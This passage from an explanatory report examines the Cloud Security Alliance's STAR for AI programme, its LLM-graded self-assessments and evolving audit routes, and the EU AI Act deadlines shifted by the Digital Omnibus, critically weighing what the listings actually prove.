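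Delays in the standards helped to change the law. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites the late standards as one reason that compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers.

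The company with the applicant-ranking tool therefore has until December 2027 to comply. It could use EN 18286 for its quality management and start on the matrix's security controls now, since it will need many of them whatever the European cybersecurity standard requires. Once that standard is final, the company should check its controls against it, because the evidence collected for CSA's questionnaire may not be what the standard calls for.

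## What a STAR for AI listing proves

A company can publish its answers to CSA's questionnaire in the STAR registry, where any buyer can read them. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Program Overview* (2023), CSA launched STAR for cloud services in 2011. It extended the program to AI in 2025. A listing can be based on the company's own answers or on an outside audit, which is Level 2. CSA has changed what the audit of an AI service must cover, so two companies with the same Level 2 badge may have passed different checks.

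### STAR for cloud services

At Level 1, a cloud company completes a questionnaire on how it meets the Cloud Controls Matrix and publishes the answers, which no outsider audits. Level 2 adds a third-party audit. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* lists two main forms of Level 2, certification and attestation, and a separate scheme for Greater China.

Certification extends an audit against ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for information security management systems. Such a system consists of the policies, risk assessments, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to run its security. Attestation extends a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls. STAR attestation uses a "Type 2" report, according to Microsoft's *Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) STAR Attestation*. A Type 2 report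 covers how well the controls worked over a period, usually several months, not just how they looked on one day.

Under both forms, the auditor checks the company against the cloud matrix as well as the underlying standard. In a certification audit, the auditor also scores the company from 1 to 15 on how effectively it manages each subject area, according to Linford & Co, an American audit firm. The scores do not appear on the public certificate, so a buyer can see that two suppliers passed but not which did better.

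### Answers graded by a language model

CSA opened Level 1 of STAR for AI on 23 October 2025 and Level 2 on 20 November. A company starts by answering the AI-CAIQ, the questionnaire on the AICM. The maker of the retailer's chatbot, for example, might answer yes to the question on separating instructions from data and explain that it labels each customer's text before passing it to the model. Once the maker publishes its answers, it has a Level 1 listing.

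Reavis said in the Cloud Security Alliance's (2025) launch release that Level 1 "establishes transparency through self-assessment". Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* suggests that buyers use the listings to compare suppliers on a consistent set of controls and find areas that need further review. That is a sensible use, because the answers are public and a rival or former employee who knows that one is false can challenge it. A company is probably also more careful with a public statement than with a private reply to one customer.

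But the company writes its own answers. Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) lets it answer "YES" for a control with minor gaps if it documents the gaps, a plan to fix them and a target date. This gives companies less reason to hide a weakness, but a buyer has to read the explanations, not just count the yeses, to find the gaps.

The next step is Valid-AI-ted, CSA's automated tool for checking the answers. CSA introduced it for cloud questionnaires in June 2025 (Security Today, *Cloud Security Alliance Brings AI-Assisted Auditing to Cloud Computing*, 2025) and extended it to the AI-CAIQ that November. A language model scores the answers and suggests improvements, and a company that passes receives a badge on its listing. According to the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), the badge means that the self-assessment met benchmarks for "completeness, clarity, and governance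 maturity" taken from CSA's guidelines for implementing and auditing the matrix. Such a tool can reject vague answers such as "we take security seriously". It can also check every company's 320 answers against the same benchmarks, which human volunteers would struggle to do.

The model that grades the answers cannot verify that they are true. A chatbot company could describe weekly attack tests that it never ran, and the model would grade only the description. A small company with sound defences and terse answers might score worse than a careless company that writes well or drafts its answers with a language model.

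The June 2025 launch terms add to this problem. Security Today reported that companies receive their scores privately, and that CSA members can resubmit as often as they like while others get ten attempts. Some companies will use the feedback only to fix their wording and still get the same badge as those that fix their security. Under these terms, buyers see neither the score nor the number of attempts, which weakens CSA's case for using scored answers to compare suppliers.

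### Does an auditor test the matrix's controls?

The first Level 2 rules did not require an auditor to check a company's AICM controls. A company needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited body, a completed AI-CAIQ and a passing score from Valid-AI-ted. The ISO auditor examined the company's AI management system, and a language model graded the company's written answers about the AICM.

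The two subjects overlap, but an auditor could conclude that the chatbot company has a good process for assessing risks without looking at how it labels customers' messages. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate confirms that a company has a process to identify and manage AI risks, but does not guarantee that people cannot misuse Anthropic's Claude or that Google's Gemini is free from bias.

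CSA presented these rules as an initial version, and on 5 March 2026 it published three documents that give auditors a larger part:

- Cloud Security Alliance's *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification* (2026) sets out how certification bodies assess a company against the AICM during an ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO/IEC 42001 audit, or an audit against both.
- Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditors Guidance Document STAR for AI Certification* (2026) supplies a maturity model, with which auditors score how effectively the company implements and manages the matrix's controls.
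- Cloud Security Alliance's *Guidelines for CPAs Providing CSA STAR or STAR for AI Attestation Program* (2026) covers the accountants' route, which adds the AICM to a SOC 2 report.

When a company goes through one of these audits, an independent auditor assesses the AICM's controls, but the company still needs a passing score from the language model.

CSA took longer to update its instructions to companies. In August 2026, Cloud Security Alliance's *Zero-to-Hero* (2026), a roadmap for applicants, still described ISO/IEC 42001 as a prerequisite and ISO/IEC 27001 as one "where applicable". Cloud Security Alliance's *Submission Guide* (2026), dated 26 October, accepts either certificate or both, and requires the auditor to make the submission. The trade press reported the full set of routes on 12 November. Catugal (2026), in *Cloud Security Alliance launches verified AI assurance level*, described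 Level 2 as new, although CSA had opened it a year earlier under the narrower rules.

| Listing | What the company needs | Who examines the AICM controls |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | A published AI-CAIQ | Nobody outside the company |
| Level 1 with Valid-AI-ted | An AI-CAIQ with a passing score | A language model grades the answers |
| Level 2, first rules (November 2025) | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a passing AI-CAIQ | A language model grades the answers; the auditor examines only the management system |
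| Level 2 certification, current rules | ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 or both, an AICM assessment and a passing AI-CAIQ | The ISO auditor, in addition to the language model |
| Level 2 attestation, current rules | SOC 2 report extended to the AICM and a passing AI-CAIQ | An independent accountant, in addition to the language model |

Audit firms that sell these services have given conflicting accounts. Colby (2026), in *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001*, wrote for Linford & Co in August that a company can reach Level 2 only if it already holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. That claim matched CSA's roadmap from the same week but is now out of date. Coalfire's *AI Governance* tells companies to engage an independent audit "to verify compliance with the 243 AICM controls". Coalfire is right that an auditor now looks at the matrix, but 243 is the number of controls in the first version. In its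 descriptions, CSA refers to assessing the matrix and scoring "control areas", but it does not promise a separate test of every control.

How thorough the assessment is matters as much as whether one took place. To check how the chatbot company separates instructions from data, an auditor might read the policy, ask for records of past tests, or watch an engineer run a test. Attestation should reveal the most about daily practice because, Catugal reports, it covers both the design of the controls and whether they operate effectively. But CSA does not describe any route that requires the auditor to attack the chatbot, so a company could pass with a product that follows a new kind of injected instruction.

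An audit also covers only the systems the company puts in scope. Before relying on a Level 2 badge, the retailer should ask which products the audit covered and, if the badge came from an attestation, request the accountant's report. SOC 2 Type 2 reports normally describe each test and its result, including failures.

### The first listings

When Level 1 opened in October 2025, before Level 2 existed, CSA named three "early leaders": Anthropic, the AI lab that makes Claude; Sierra, which sells conversational AI to businesses; and Zendesk, which makes customer-service software. CSA said all three had posted their ISO/IEC 42001 certificates in the registry. Only Zendesk had also submitted an AI-CAIQ, and CSA recognised it as the first company to supply both.

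Sierra's entry shows how easily a buyer could misread the registry. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Conversational AI* (2025) displays the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate beside a Level 1 self-assessment, but the self-assessment covers the Cloud Controls Matrix. The registry also displays certifications from other bodies, including AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents that the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) added in June 2026. A company can therefore be listed with an AI credential without having answered any questions about the AICM.

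Microsoft and Zendesk became the first companies at Level 2 on 20 November 2025, the day it opened, and both qualified under the first rules. CSA called the result a "certification" in its press release and a "designation" in its explanatory post. "Designation" was the better word because the rules did not require anyone to certify a company against the AICM. Microsoft also used "certification" in its announcement but explained what the listing was based on. Vaiti (2025), in *Microsoft leads the way earning CSA STAR for AI 42001*, wrote that the achievement pairs ISO/IEC 42001 certification with CSA's "AI-specific transparency artifacts".

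Zendesk's security chief, Vinay Patel, said that Level 2 gives customers "independently validated assurance of how we manage AI responsibly". That fairly describes the ISO certificate, but it would mislead customers who took it to mean that an auditor had checked Zendesk's answers on the matrix.

BriefGlance's *Andesite AI Secures Cloud Security Alliance AI-STAR Level 2 Certification* reports that on 28 January 2026 the cybersecurity company Andesite AI became the third company to reach Level 2. That appears to be the latest published count, and Catugal gives no newer one. All three qualified before CSA published its documents for auditors. CSA does not appear to have said whether the three companies must now undergo the fuller assessment, so their customers would have to ask.

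### Evidence of effect

The AICM won a 2026 CSO Award from CSO, a publication for security executives. Security Boulevard calls the award "meaningful validation" from people who make security decisions for large companies. According to the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) announcement, the awards honour projects for business value and thought leadership. Reavis said there that the matrix represents a commitment to "measurable impact", and CSA says it enables organisations to "measurably reduce risk", but CSA reports no measurement of either. The award shows that the judges thought well of the matrix, but it doesn't show whether the matrix prevents attacks.

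No published study appears to have tested whether organisations that adopt the AICM or join STAR suffer fewer incidents, or whether buyers who consult the registry choose safer suppliers. CSA publishes case studies, including one on how STAR streamlines supplier assessment and reduces "questionnaire fatigue". Such a case study can show that a company found the programme convenient, but not how the company would have fared without it.

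Incident rates would be hard to interpret even if someone collected them. Companies that volunteer for an audit probably had better security to begin with, so they would tend to have fewer incidents whether or not the audit helped. Also, only three companies were at Level 2 in January, which is far too few to compare.

Researchers could test buyers' decisions more easily. They could describe several suppliers with known weaknesses to a group of security staff, show the registry listings to half of them, and see which half chose the safer supplier more often. Testing Valid-AI-ted would be simpler still. Someone could submit accurate answers about a system, then equally polished false ones, and compare the scores. CSA, which owns the tool, could run that test itself.
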